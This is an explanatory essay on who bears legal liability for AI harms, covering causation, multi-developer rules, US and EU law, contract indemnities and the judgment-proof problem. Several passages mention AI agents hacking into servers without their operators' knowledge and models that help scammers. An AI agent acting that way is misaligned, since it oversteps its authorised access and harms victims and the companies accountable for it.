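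An agent can also delegate work to thousands of subagents. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center warns that no human can then easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Without that record, a jury has little basis for deciding whether the fault lay with the model or with how the company set it up.

Legislators could decide in advance who is liable. A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would give developers conditional immunity when licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use their products. According to PYMNTS, developers would have to publish a model card and key design specifications to qualify. In effect, the professional would be responsible for the tool, as a doctor is for choosing a drug, provided the developer had disclosed enough for the professional to judge it.

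Developers hire outside firms to test their models, sometimes by asking the models to break into practice systems. If the contractor forgets to cut the test off from the internet and the model attacks a real company, the contractor could clearly be held liable. Under the ordinary US rule, the developer is not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, only for its own carelessness in choosing or instructing the contractor. Courts make an exception for inherently dangerous work, but it is unclear whether they would apply it to testing a model trained to hack. If they did not, a developer could move some of its riskiest work to a small firm with few assets and leave victims to sue that firm.

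### When the model only made the harm more likely

In many cases nobody can tell whether a particular victim would have been harmed without the developer's conduct, but statistics can show that the conduct increased harm overall. Suppose that 100 people in a city normally lose $10,000 each to a type of scam every year. After a developer carelessly releases a model that is good at such scams, the number of victims rises to 140 a year. The *relative risk*, RR, is the new rate divided by the old one, here 1.4.

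The release caused 40 of the 140 losses, and no one knows which 40. For any one victim, the chance that the release was responsible is 40/140, or 29%. In general,

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

The victim in a civil case has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a probability above one half. The formula gives more than one half only when RR is greater than 2. At an RR of 1.4, all 140 victims lose their cases, although the developer caused 29% of the harm.

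| RR | Victims | Losses the release caused | Probability in each case | Harm the developer caused | Damages it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 140 | 40 | 29% | $0.4 million | $0 |
| 1.9 | 190 | 90 | 47% | $0.9 million | $0 |
| 2.1 | 210 | 110 | 52% | $1.1 million | $2.1 million |
| 5 | 500 | 400 | 80% | $4 million | $5 million |

The table assumes that every victim sues and can prove everything else. When RR is above 2, the developer pays too much, because it also compensates the 100 people who would have lost their money anyway. The larger problem for deterrence is that damages drop to zero once RR falls to 2. A developer that reduces RR from 2.1 to 1.9 prevents $0.2 million of harm and saves $2.1 million in damages, but reducing it from 1.9 to 1 would prevent another $0.9 million of harm and save nothing. In terms of the expected share paid, *a* is zero for every release with an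 RR of 2 or less, however good the forensic evidence.

Proportional liability would remove the all-or-nothing cutoff. Each victim would receive their loss multiplied by the probability that the developer caused it. At an RR of 1.4, all 140 would get about $2,860, and the total would be the $0.4 million that the developer caused. American courts have accepted something like this mainly in medical malpractice. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis had cut a lung cancer patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died either way, but the Washington Supreme Court let the claim go ahead.

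Some courts have explicitly applied a relative-risk threshold of 2 in drug and chemical cases. When the US Supreme Court sent the *Daubert* case back in the 1990s, the appeals court required families to show that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. According to Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, expects AI to raise problems like those courts have faced in pharmaceutical, toxic-tort and malpractice cases. He is leading a project on AI liability for the American Law Institute, a private body whose statements of the law judges often follow.

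Causation is probably harder for victims to prove with AI than the comparison with drugs suggests. A drug stays the same for decades, and prescriptions show who took it. Developers replace their models every few months, often before anybody could finish a study, and they hold most of the data on who used what. But conversation logs can settle individual cases, which drug records seldom do. If the logs show the scammer drafting the letter the victim received, the 29% hardly matters. The formula can also mislead when a model brings forward harm that would have happened later, because those victims don't show up as extra cases.

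The problem is worst for common harms such as fraud and suicide, where many cases would have occurred without any AI. A new kind of disaster has almost no background rate, so the relative risk would be very high. If investigators linked an engineered virus to a particular model, few would argue that the outbreak would have happened anyway.

### Three developers and no way to tell which

The evidence may also show that an AI system contributed to the harm without showing which developer's system it was. Suppose that three developers account for 45%, 35% and 20% of the relevant use, their models are equally risky, and a victim has lost $10 million. Under the ordinary standard, the victim's claim against each developer fails because none is more likely than not to be the source, even though one of the three certainly is.

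American courts have occasionally relaxed the standard. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show which hunter had fired it. The California Supreme Court made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his, a rule called *alternative liability*. The rule requires that every possible culprit was careless and, usually, that all of them are defendants. If one of the three developers had taken reasonable care, the victim could not use the rule, because that developer might have caused the harm.

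*Market-share liability* comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The plaintiffs developed tumours after their mothers had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and by the time the daughters fell ill, nobody could say whose pills a given mother had taken. The California Supreme Court allowed a plaintiff to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, and made each pay in proportion to its share. It later confirmed that no company had to cover another's part.

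*Joint and several liability* applies instead when a court has already found that several parties contributed to one injury. The victim may collect the full damages from any of them, and that defendant can then try to recover the others' shares. It would apply if a criminal had used all three models in one attack. Many states have abolished or restricted this rule.

| Rule | Developer with 45% | Developer with 35% | Developer with 20% | Victim collects if the 20% developer is bankrupt |
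|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Alternative liability, if all three were careless | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | $10 million |
| Market-share liability | $4.5 million | $3.5 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Joint and several liability, if all three contributed | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | $10 million |

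The rules also affect whether developers have a reason to keep records. Under the ordinary standard, the developer with 45% of use wins without offering any evidence. Under alternative liability, it avoids liability only by proving that its model was not the source, so it has a reason to keep complete logs. If it proves that, the developer with 35% accounts for 35/55, or 64%, of the remaining use, and the victim could win against it even under the ordinary standard.

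Market-share liability compensates victims well but deters developers less than it appears to. Suppose that the developer with a 20% share spends money on safeguards that prevent $10 million of harm from its own model. The total that the three developers must pay falls by $10 million, but its own payments fall by only $2 million, and the other two save the remaining $8 million. Its expected share paid for this decision is therefore 0.2, well below the 0.6 required in the example of the $300 million precaution.

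Market-share liability also depends on the products being alike. DES pills were identical, but models differ greatly in how readily they help a criminal. If the model with 20% of use is three times as likely as the others to produce the harm, its developer causes 43% of the cases (60/140) but pays for only 20% of them. The largest developer, with 45% of use, pays for 45% of the cases but causes 32%. The *Hamilton* court refused to apply market shares to guns partly for this reason. Most courts have refused to apply them to products other than DES, so victims of AI should not expect market-share liability without legislation.

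### What American courts and bills have changed so far

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI over the suicide of her son after conversations with a chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed. Loughran and Jones explain in *Artificial intelligence on trial* that the companies had argued that a chatbot is a service. The judge held that the defects Garcia alleged, such as the lack of age verification and of a way to report problems, concerned the app as a product and not the ideas it expressed. She also declined to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds.

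The ruling on Google matters more for cases with several parties. Google said it had not provided the chatbot. Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying language model and supplied the computing infrastructure, and the judge found these allegations enough to treat Google as the possible maker of a defective component. A developer whose model is part of another company's product may therefore be liable along with that company.

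The ruling addressed only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would amount to a claim. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death, and other judges are free to disagree with the ruling. *Garcia* did not change the law on causation, the question that most needed an answer.

California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, according to *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. Defendants can still argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Those are the arguments that win cases, so the law probably changes less than its supporters hope.

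Hacking by agents raises the further problem of intent. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over unauthorised access if they lose at least $5,000, but it generally requires intentional or knowing conduct. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that a company whose agent broke into a server without its knowledge may not meet that standard. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar point at the Senate hearing on 30 September, where he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, Roll Call reported. Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose that courts solve the problem themselves, in a paper summarised by Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*. Courts would infer intent from an agent's conduct, such as whether it kept pursuing a goal past obstacles, and attribute it to the people or companies behind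 the agent.

On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the statute. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either one.

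The words "had reason to know" would make ignorance a poor defence, so developers would gain less by not looking for dangerous abilities. In the 2026 break-ins the developers ran the agents themselves, so both duties might apply to the same company. But the bill covers only hacking. And if a customer's agent did the damage, the developer could presumably still argue, as in the pensioner's case, that reasonable safeguards would not have prevented it.

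The House proposal is at an earlier stage. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm. Third parties most need this help because they have no contract with the developer and no access to its records.

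An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. It would not relax the causation test. Developers would be liable when their failure to take reasonable care was "a proximate cause of harm", as quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Its time limit is more generous, giving victims four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Victims who knew of the harm would not lose their claims while they were reasonably unaware that an AI system had caused it.

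Congress had enacted no statute on agents' liability by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright published its analysis. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Democrats are preparing new legislation for the next Congress.

### Europe's presumptions

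The European Union has gone further in easing the claimant's burden of proof. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, classes software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

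The directive also makes causation easier to prove. If the product was defective and the damage is the kind that defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. In the example with an RR of 1.4, a developer might try to do so with the 29% figure. It is unclear how judges would respond, but if they rejected the argument, all 140 victims could win.

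Several parties can be liable for the whole amount, including the maker of a defective component such as a language model. If a third party such as a hacker contributed to the harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim the same amount. This avoids the shortfall in damages that anonymous users could cause in an American case like *St. Clair*.

The range of harm covered is much narrower. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Property and data that they use only for professional purposes are excluded. The pensioner's $40,000 loss would not count because it is purely financial, and the break-in at Hugging Face would not count because Hugging Face is a company. But the directive might have made a large difference in a case like *Garcia*.

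The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a model released earlier falls under the 1985 directive unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product. Victims also depend on their country writing the rules into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025, leaving parliament about a year to pass it. If a country misses the deadline, a victim cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, and can only ask judges to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

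The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have covered part of what the first measure leaves out. It dealt with claims based on fault under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and presumed that a company's proven breach of duty had influenced what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Companies, and people who lose only money, therefore still depend on each member state's fault rules, without these aids to proof.

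### Moving the bill by contract

Contracts can change who pays for a harm even after a court has decided who caused it. They can do this through an *indemnity*, which is a promise to reimburse somebody else's losses. Developers write their own terms, and most customers have little power to change them. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest providers has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

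A stranger who is hurt never signed those terms, so they can still sue the developer. Suppose the stranger wins $10 million and the customer has agreed to indemnify the developer. If the customer can pay the full $10 million, the developer ends up paying nothing. If the customer has only $1 million, the developer bears the other $9 million. An indemnity therefore protects the developer well against moderate losses but poorly against disasters.

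The standard economic defence of such terms is that they put the risk on whoever can best control it, and that customers will pay less for a riskier product. This defence works for the payroll company that switched off human approval, but it works badly for flaws that arise in training, because customers can't inspect the model closely enough to find them or demand a discount. Customers then bear the cost of the developer's choices and can respond only by using the product less.

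Developers sometimes accept risk instead. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI promised to cover the costs of copyright suits against certain customers, apparently because fear of being sued was deterring buyers. Customers could presumably obtain similar promises about rogue agents if enough of them insisted, but they would have a weaker motive to do so because the promises would mainly protect strangers.

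Several American proposals would restrict contract terms that shift or limit developers' liability. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would void business contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability to others. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable and apply joint and several liability where developer and deployer both contributed to the harm. In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive already forbids manufacturers from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person.

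The AI LEAD Act would also void such terms. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that, under an unusual provision of the Act, a deployer may have to pay what the developer would have owed if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then seek reimbursement, though an insolvent developer would have little to give. Victims would be more likely to collect, and businesses would have a reason to check a developer's finances before buying from it, or to avoid small and foreign developers.

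### Harms that have no plaintiff

All these rules depend on somebody bringing a case. In their account for insurers, Loughran and Jones list harms that critics already attribute to AI and related technologies, including emotional dependence on chatbots, a polluted information environment and an erosion of social trust. Some people who became dependent on chatbots have sued. It is hard to imagine who would sue over the other two harms, or what they would ask for.

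Suppose that machine-written junk wastes five minutes a week for each of 50 million people. Valued at $20 an hour, that is about $87 a person each year, or $4.3 billion in total. An $87 claim is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A class action could combine the claims, but tort law does not usually recognise wasted time as an injury, and American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. The harm also comes from thousands of users of many models, so the three-developer problem would arise in every case. Because the harm builds up over years, there is no obvious point at which to set a baseline, and RR cannot be calculated without one.

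State governments can sue on the public's behalf. They obtained settlements worth tens of billions of dollars from opioid makers and distributors, partly by arguing that the companies had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. But this argument can fail, as it did in 2021, when Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected it and threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. St. Clair's suit against xAI also includes a public nuisance claim, though she has an injury of her own.

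Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Besides money, he wants the court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved, according to Dickinson Wright. A state can make such a request without finding an individual victim, but a judge who granted it would have to decide which third parties qualify and what their approval must cover, much as a regulator would.

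## Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care

Even a plaintiff who proves their whole case can collect no more than the developer can pay. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court would award, even if it could pay half. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) found that how much this weakens the incentive to take care depends on the liability rule.

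### The asset threshold under each rule

Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it would cause only $30,000 of harm. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral firm in the same position weighs the cost of care against p × A, the chance of harm times its assets, instead of p × L, the chance of harm times the full loss.

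The $300 million precaution described earlier halves a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss. A developer that is certain to be held liable saves 0.5% of its payable assets a year in expected damages, so the precaution is worth buying only if those assets exceed $60 billion.

Under negligence, a developer that takes due care owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. The precaution removes the whole expected payment of 1% × A, so it is worth buying once payable assets exceed $30 billion. A developer with $50 billion would skip the precaution under strict liability but take it under negligence, though it couldn't pay for the disaster under either rule.

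Developers can usually spend a little more or a little less on safety, so the example is more realistic if spending can vary continuously. Suppose every additional $300 million a year halves the remaining risk, with smaller sums reducing it along the same curve. The efficient amount of safety spending is then about $362 million a year.

| Payable assets | Spending under strict liability | Yearly risk | Spending under negligence | Yearly risk |
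|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $0 | 1% | $0 | 1% |
| $40 billion | $0 | 1% | $362 million | 0.43% |
| $50 billion | $62 million | 0.87% | $362 million | 0.43% |
| $80 billion | $266 million | 0.54% | $362 million | 0.43% |
| $100 billion or more | $362 million | 0.43% | $362 million | 0.43% |

Under strict liability, care falls much faster than assets do. A developer that could pay half of the loss spends about a sixth of the efficient amount on care, and one with assets below about $43 billion spends nothing. Under negligence, a developer spends nothing if its assets are below about $36 billion and the full efficient amount if they are above that. Shavell proved the general form of both results.

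A developer in this position would not normally buy insurance to cover the damages it couldn't pay. If it had $50 billion and bought $100 billion of cover at a fair price, the premium would be $1 billion a year at a 1% annual risk, and half of that would pay for losses it would never have borne itself. Shavell concludes that a risk-neutral firm would buy no cover. He finds that a law requiring insurance can lead firms to take more care if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less care if insurers can't, a result he developed further in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005).

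### What the lower threshold assumes

The $30 billion figure depends on a court being able to determine what due care was, and there is no agreed list of precautions for frontier AI. If courts took common industry practice as the test and developers typically spent $50 million a year on the relevant safeguards, negligence would give no developer a reason to spend $362 million, however rich it was. Strict liability doesn't require a court to choose the right level of care, but it works only if the developer has enough assets for the damages to matter to it.

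The figure also depends on how courts handle causation. In Shavell's model, a careless firm pays for every accident, including those that due care would not have prevented. If a court could identify and exclude those, the threshold would be $60 billion under both rules.

A court with only statistics could not tell which disasters the missing precaution caused. Because the precaution exactly halves the risk, the chance that its absence caused a given disaster is 50%, just short of "more likely than not". The victims would lose, and negligence would give the developer no incentive to take it. If the precaution had cut the risk from 1% to 0.4%, the chance would be 60%, the victims would win every case, and the $30 billion threshold would apply. A small difference in the evidence can therefore remove the advantage of negligence for deterring a developer with limited assets.

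Negligence also does not stop a developer from releasing a model that should not be released. Suppose a model would earn $600 million a year and give users no benefit beyond what they pay. Even with the precaution, it would cost $800 million a year, made up of $300 million in the developer's own costs and $500 million in expected harm to strangers, so releasing it does more harm than good. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay for all the harm would not release it, but one with only $50 billion in assets would release it without the precaution and expect to keep $100 million. Under negligence, that developer would release it with the precaution and keep $300 million. Shavell points out that even a firm with ample assets has this incentive under negligence, because taking due care frees it from paying for the harm that remains.

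### Firms close to insolvency

Shavell assumed for simplicity that care takes effort and does not use up the firm's money. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, let care cost money and found that a firm at risk of bankruptcy may take too little care or too much. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain why it may take too much. If an accident bankrupts the firm, each dollar it has already spent on care is a dollar that victims can no longer collect. When the chance of such an accident is p percent, each dollar spent on care therefore lowers the firm's expected damages by p cents, and the firm bears only the rest of the cost.

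For example, suppose that a firm has $10 million and a 50% chance of causing a $12 million accident. A precaution costing $1.25 million would reduce the chance to 40%. This would prevent $1.2 million of expected harm, so the precaution would cost society slightly more than it saves. Without it, the firm expects to lose $5 million. With it, the firm spends $1.25 million and has a 40% chance of losing its remaining $8.75 million, for an expected total of $4.75 million, so the firm buys the precaution.

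This effect helps little with rare disasters, as Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, following a later remark by Shavell. Trout works for an AI insurer, but the arithmetic is easy to check. In the $300 million example, the effect lowers the threshold under strict liability from $60 billion to $59.7 billion. It would matter more for a small contractor whose work often went wrong.

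Beard's result also complicates the comparison between strict liability and negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, argue that negligence may be worse than strict liability, better or the same, depending on the kind of precaution. But some of the extra care under strict liability may be the overspending that Beard described. Miceli and Segerson still find that negligence leads to efficient care over a wider range of assets than strict liability does. For disasters with a 1% chance each year, the effect that spending on care has on the firm's remaining assets is probably too small to reverse that finding.

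A failing firm also has a reason to gamble. As the American Economic Association explains, a big bet may be worth making if bankruptcy would wipe out the damages. Suppose a developer has $5 billion left after its debts and is considering a rushed release. The release has a 20% chance of earning $30 billion and an 80% chance of causing $20 billion of losses, mostly to other people. On average it loses $10 billion. But the shareholders can lose only their $5 billion, so they expect to gain $6 billion and lose $4 billion. A developer with $100 billion would bear the whole $20 billion loss and refuse the bet. In the 1980s, when regulators let insolvent American savings and loan associations stay open, many gambled in the same way by making riskier loans with insured deposits.

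Owners sometimes have more to lose than victims could collect, which gives them more reason to take care. A developer might be worth $70 billion because of its staff and prospects, while victims of a disaster could recover only $20 billion after the staff had left. If the disaster would destroy the company, its owners have $70 billion at stake, and the $300 million precaution is worth buying even under strict liability. Payable assets can therefore understate deterrence, though they still measure what victims would receive. Trout also expects a firm intent on survival to take more care as the risk of insolvency from liability grows. But this motive is weakest in a company that already expects to fail, which is also the company most tempted to gamble.

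### Texas oil and gas producers

The best evidence that firms behave roughly as the theory predicts comes from Texas. Oil and gas operators are supposed to plug their wells with cement when production ends, because an open well can pollute groundwater. Plugging costs thousands of dollars a well, and an operator that went bankrupt could leave the job to the state. In 2001 and 2002 the state collected only about $1.7 million of the $5.2 million in penalties it had imposed for breaking oil and gas rules. When a penalty went unpaid, it was usually because the company had closed and had no assets.

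In 2002 Texas began to require a bond from every well operator. A bond is a guarantee, typically sold by an insurer, that pays the state if the operator leaves damage behind. The bonds were small, and one of $25,000 could cover up to ten wells. Insurers usually charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond amount each year, but could charge more than 10% to 15% for operators with weak finances or poor safety records.

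Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effect by comparing operators that renewed their annual licences just before it began with those that renewed just after. Each operator had to comply at its next renewal. The renewal month, which depended on when the operator had first applied for a licence, was close to random.

The share of operators that left the industry at renewal rose by about five percentage points, from the usual 10% or so, according to the online appendix to Boomhower's paper. In an earlier version of the study, in his *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), the increase was about 12 points among the smallest two-fifths of producers and about five among the next two-fifths, with no change among the largest fifth. The smaller producers that stayed cut their output by about 5%, and the same calculation for neighbouring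 years showed no clear effect. Other companies, generally larger ones with better environmental records, took over most of the lost production.

Pollution risks fell too. Before the rule, operators leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month, compared with about three a month afterwards. Violations of environmental rules dropped by about 23%. These findings are a little less certain than the finding on exits, because they come mainly from comparing outcomes before and after the rule, and something else could have changed at the same time. Still, the drop in abandoned wells was sudden, and it was concentrated among small firms, as the theory predicts.

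Frontier developers look more like the largest fifth of Texas producers, which did not respond, but a firm's size matters here only relative to the loss it could cause. A large oil company can usually pay for a well blowout, whose total cost can reach tens of millions of dollars. An AI developer that could cause a loss several times what it could pay would be like a family business with five wells, at least for that kind of loss. In a lawsuit by one injured user, the same developer would be like the large oil company. Trout similarly says that being judgment-proof matters to rich firms only in large catastrophes.

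The small number of frontier AI developers limits which other lessons from Texas apply to them. More than 5,000 companies produced oil or gas in Texas in 2001, so insurers had many accidents to learn from, and hundreds of small producers could leave without disrupting supply. Frontier developers have no record of catastrophes from which insurers could calculate a premium. If a bonding rule drove out one developer, the others would probably take over its customers, but the market would become noticeably more concentrated.

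Developers are also growing, and having more assets should lead them to take more care. But if their models become more dangerous at the same rate, the fraction of a disaster they could pay for won't improve. Federal oil policy shows how easily a requirement fixed in dollars can fall behind costs. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), which campaigns against wasteful spending, government auditors found that the average bond on federal land in 2019 was $2,122 a well, about 3% of the estimated $71,000 cost of cleaning up. The government had set the minimum bonds in 1951 and 1960. It has since raised them, but a new proposal, which the group opposes, would bring back the old amounts for single leases and statewide bonds.

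### Moving the hazard into a smaller company

A large company can also limit the assets available to pay damages by giving dangerous work to a company with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for evidence of this in a 1990 study of American industries. During the 1970s, courts were making companies pay more often for slow-developing diseases, such as cancers caused by chemicals at work. Ringleb and Wiggins found that small firms had multiplied in the industries where workers were most exposed to such hazards. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

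Boomhower warns that comparisons between industries can mislead, because dangerous industries may differ from safe ones in other ways that favour small firms. A similar objection applies to a 2002 study by Anna Alberini and David Austin, who compared toxic releases in states with strict liability and states with negligence rules. Accidents were less likely under strict liability, except among the smallest firms. That fits the theory, but states that adopt strict liability may also enforce their other rules more firmly.

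*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, follows hundreds of thousands of individual oil wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of the wells changed operators in a typical year, and the least valuable ones tended to go to smaller companies. Wells that had stopped producing were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years after a transfer than wells that had not changed hands, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a 2026 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The gap was about nine points between wells that large firms sold to small ones and wells that large firms kept.

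Small operators may have a legitimate reason to buy old wells, because their lower costs let them keep a poor well running longer. That would explain the sales, but not why wells that no longer produce go unplugged. The wells they bought may also have been harder to plug, so avoiding liability probably accounts for only part of the gap.

In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied the effects of *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), in which the Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. They compared parts of the country where courts already protected parent companies, and the ruling changed little, with parts where it changed more. Toxic emissions from the newly protected companies' subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9% after the ruling. The plants do not seem to have produced more, but they apparently spent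 less on pollution controls.

This study is closer to frontier AI than the others in one respect, because some of the companies that responded had plenty of money. The ruling reduced the money that victims and regulators could reach without making any company poorer. A technology group could also limit what victims could reach by putting a risky model in a separate company that rented its computing power from the parent. But a model whose value depends on a famous brand and a large staff would be harder to separate than an old oil well, and customers might not trust a developer with no assets behind it.

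*Bestfoods* shields parent companies, so it does not apply to developers without one, though their investors already risk only the money they have put in. Emissions rose by less than a tenth, presumably because permits, fines and neighbours' complaints still restrained the plants. AI developers face fewer binding safety rules, so weaker liability could have a larger effect on them. Shavell proposed extending liability to parent companies and others that can control the firm, which should work where they have assets of their own. He also suggested criminal penalties, because managers who have little to lose financially may still fear prison.

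### Underground fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, and a leak can cost more to clean up than a small station is worth. Federal rules therefore require owners to show that they could pay, usually $500,000 or $1 million per leak. Many states set up public funds that satisfied this requirement for a flat fee, so the owner of a rusting tank paid the same as the owner of a new one. Private insurers instead charged according to the tank's age, material and equipment.

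Haitao Yin, Alexander Pfaff and Howard Kunreuther found in 2011 that leaks decreased in seven states after owners had to buy private insurance. Boomhower points out that their figures covered whole states, so it is hard to tell from them which owners changed their behaviour. Another study published that year, by Yin, Kunreuther and Matthew White, used 14 years of records from individual facilities. When Michigan ended its public fund and owners turned to private insurers, leaks became more than 20% less frequent. The researchers estimated that this amounted to over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years.

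In the tank studies, owners under both systems had somebody to pay for the cleanup, but they took more care when a riskier tank cost more to insure. This suggests that guaranteeing payment is not enough to produce care. Charging riskier AI developers higher premiums could have the same effect if insurers could tell careful developers from careless ones. But a model's tendency to misbehave is much harder to check than a tank's age and material, and models change every few months. Also, while an insurer can pay for many $1 million leaks, a $100 billion loss could leave both the insurer and the developer unable to pay.

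## What frontier developers could pay, set against the losses they might cause

In 2025 Trout, who works for an insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asked which developers a sudden $20 billion judgment would bankrupt. He chose that figure because he thinks it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and it is not an estimate of the damage an AI disaster would do. His employer did not fund the research, though it could gain from the compulsory insurance he recommends.

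### Trout's $20 billion test

Trout thought it extremely unlikely that the judgment would bankrupt Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. He put each company's net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The web pages he cites give total assets, before subtracting debts, but correcting this doesn't change his conclusion. At the end of 2024, Alphabet had net assets of about $325 billion and Meta about $183 billion. Alphabet could have paid $20 billion with about ten weeks of that year's profit, and Meta with about four months'.

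Small laboratories could not pay the judgment. It would have been 200 times the annualised revenue of Cohere, which was about $100 million when Trout wrote, and more than 600 times that of Mistral, which was about $30 million. Most of what such companies own is software, know-how and reputation, which fetch little in a bankruptcy. Their employees can also leave, and California, where many AI researchers work, does not enforce noncompete clauses.

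Trout was unsure whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay $20 billion. OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and, by one report, lost about $5 billion. It probably did not have that much on hand, but investors had just valued it at $300 billion and might have put in more money. They might also have tried to sell their shares, which could have forced it into bankruptcy.

Trout considered xAI financially safer because it had a large supercomputer and the backing of Elon Musk, whose fortune he put at $374 billion. But victims could not normally make Musk pay, since he is only a shareholder. He might choose to rescue the company to protect his investment. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, which gives it a richer parent, but if xAI remains a separate subsidiary, victims would face the barrier that the Supreme Court strengthened in *Bestfoods*. Trout could not tell whether xAI owned or rented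 the 200,000 chips in its supercomputer, worth about $4 billion. If it rented them, victims could not claim them.

### Anthropic's cash and its commitments

Anthropic's finances have changed greatly since then. In October 2026 it published a draft prospectus, the document an American company must file before selling shares to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, quotes its statement that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June and held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. A $20 billion judgment would use up about 15% of that $131.7 billion. Anthropic also reported a loss of more than $80 billion for the half-year, but $72 billion of it was a non-cash accounting charge reflecting the rising value of its own shares.

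According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic has also committed to spending around $450 billion on computing power over the next seven to ten years, and can't cancel most of these commitments. They include $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. The commitments are therefore about three and a half to six times the money Anthropic had in June.

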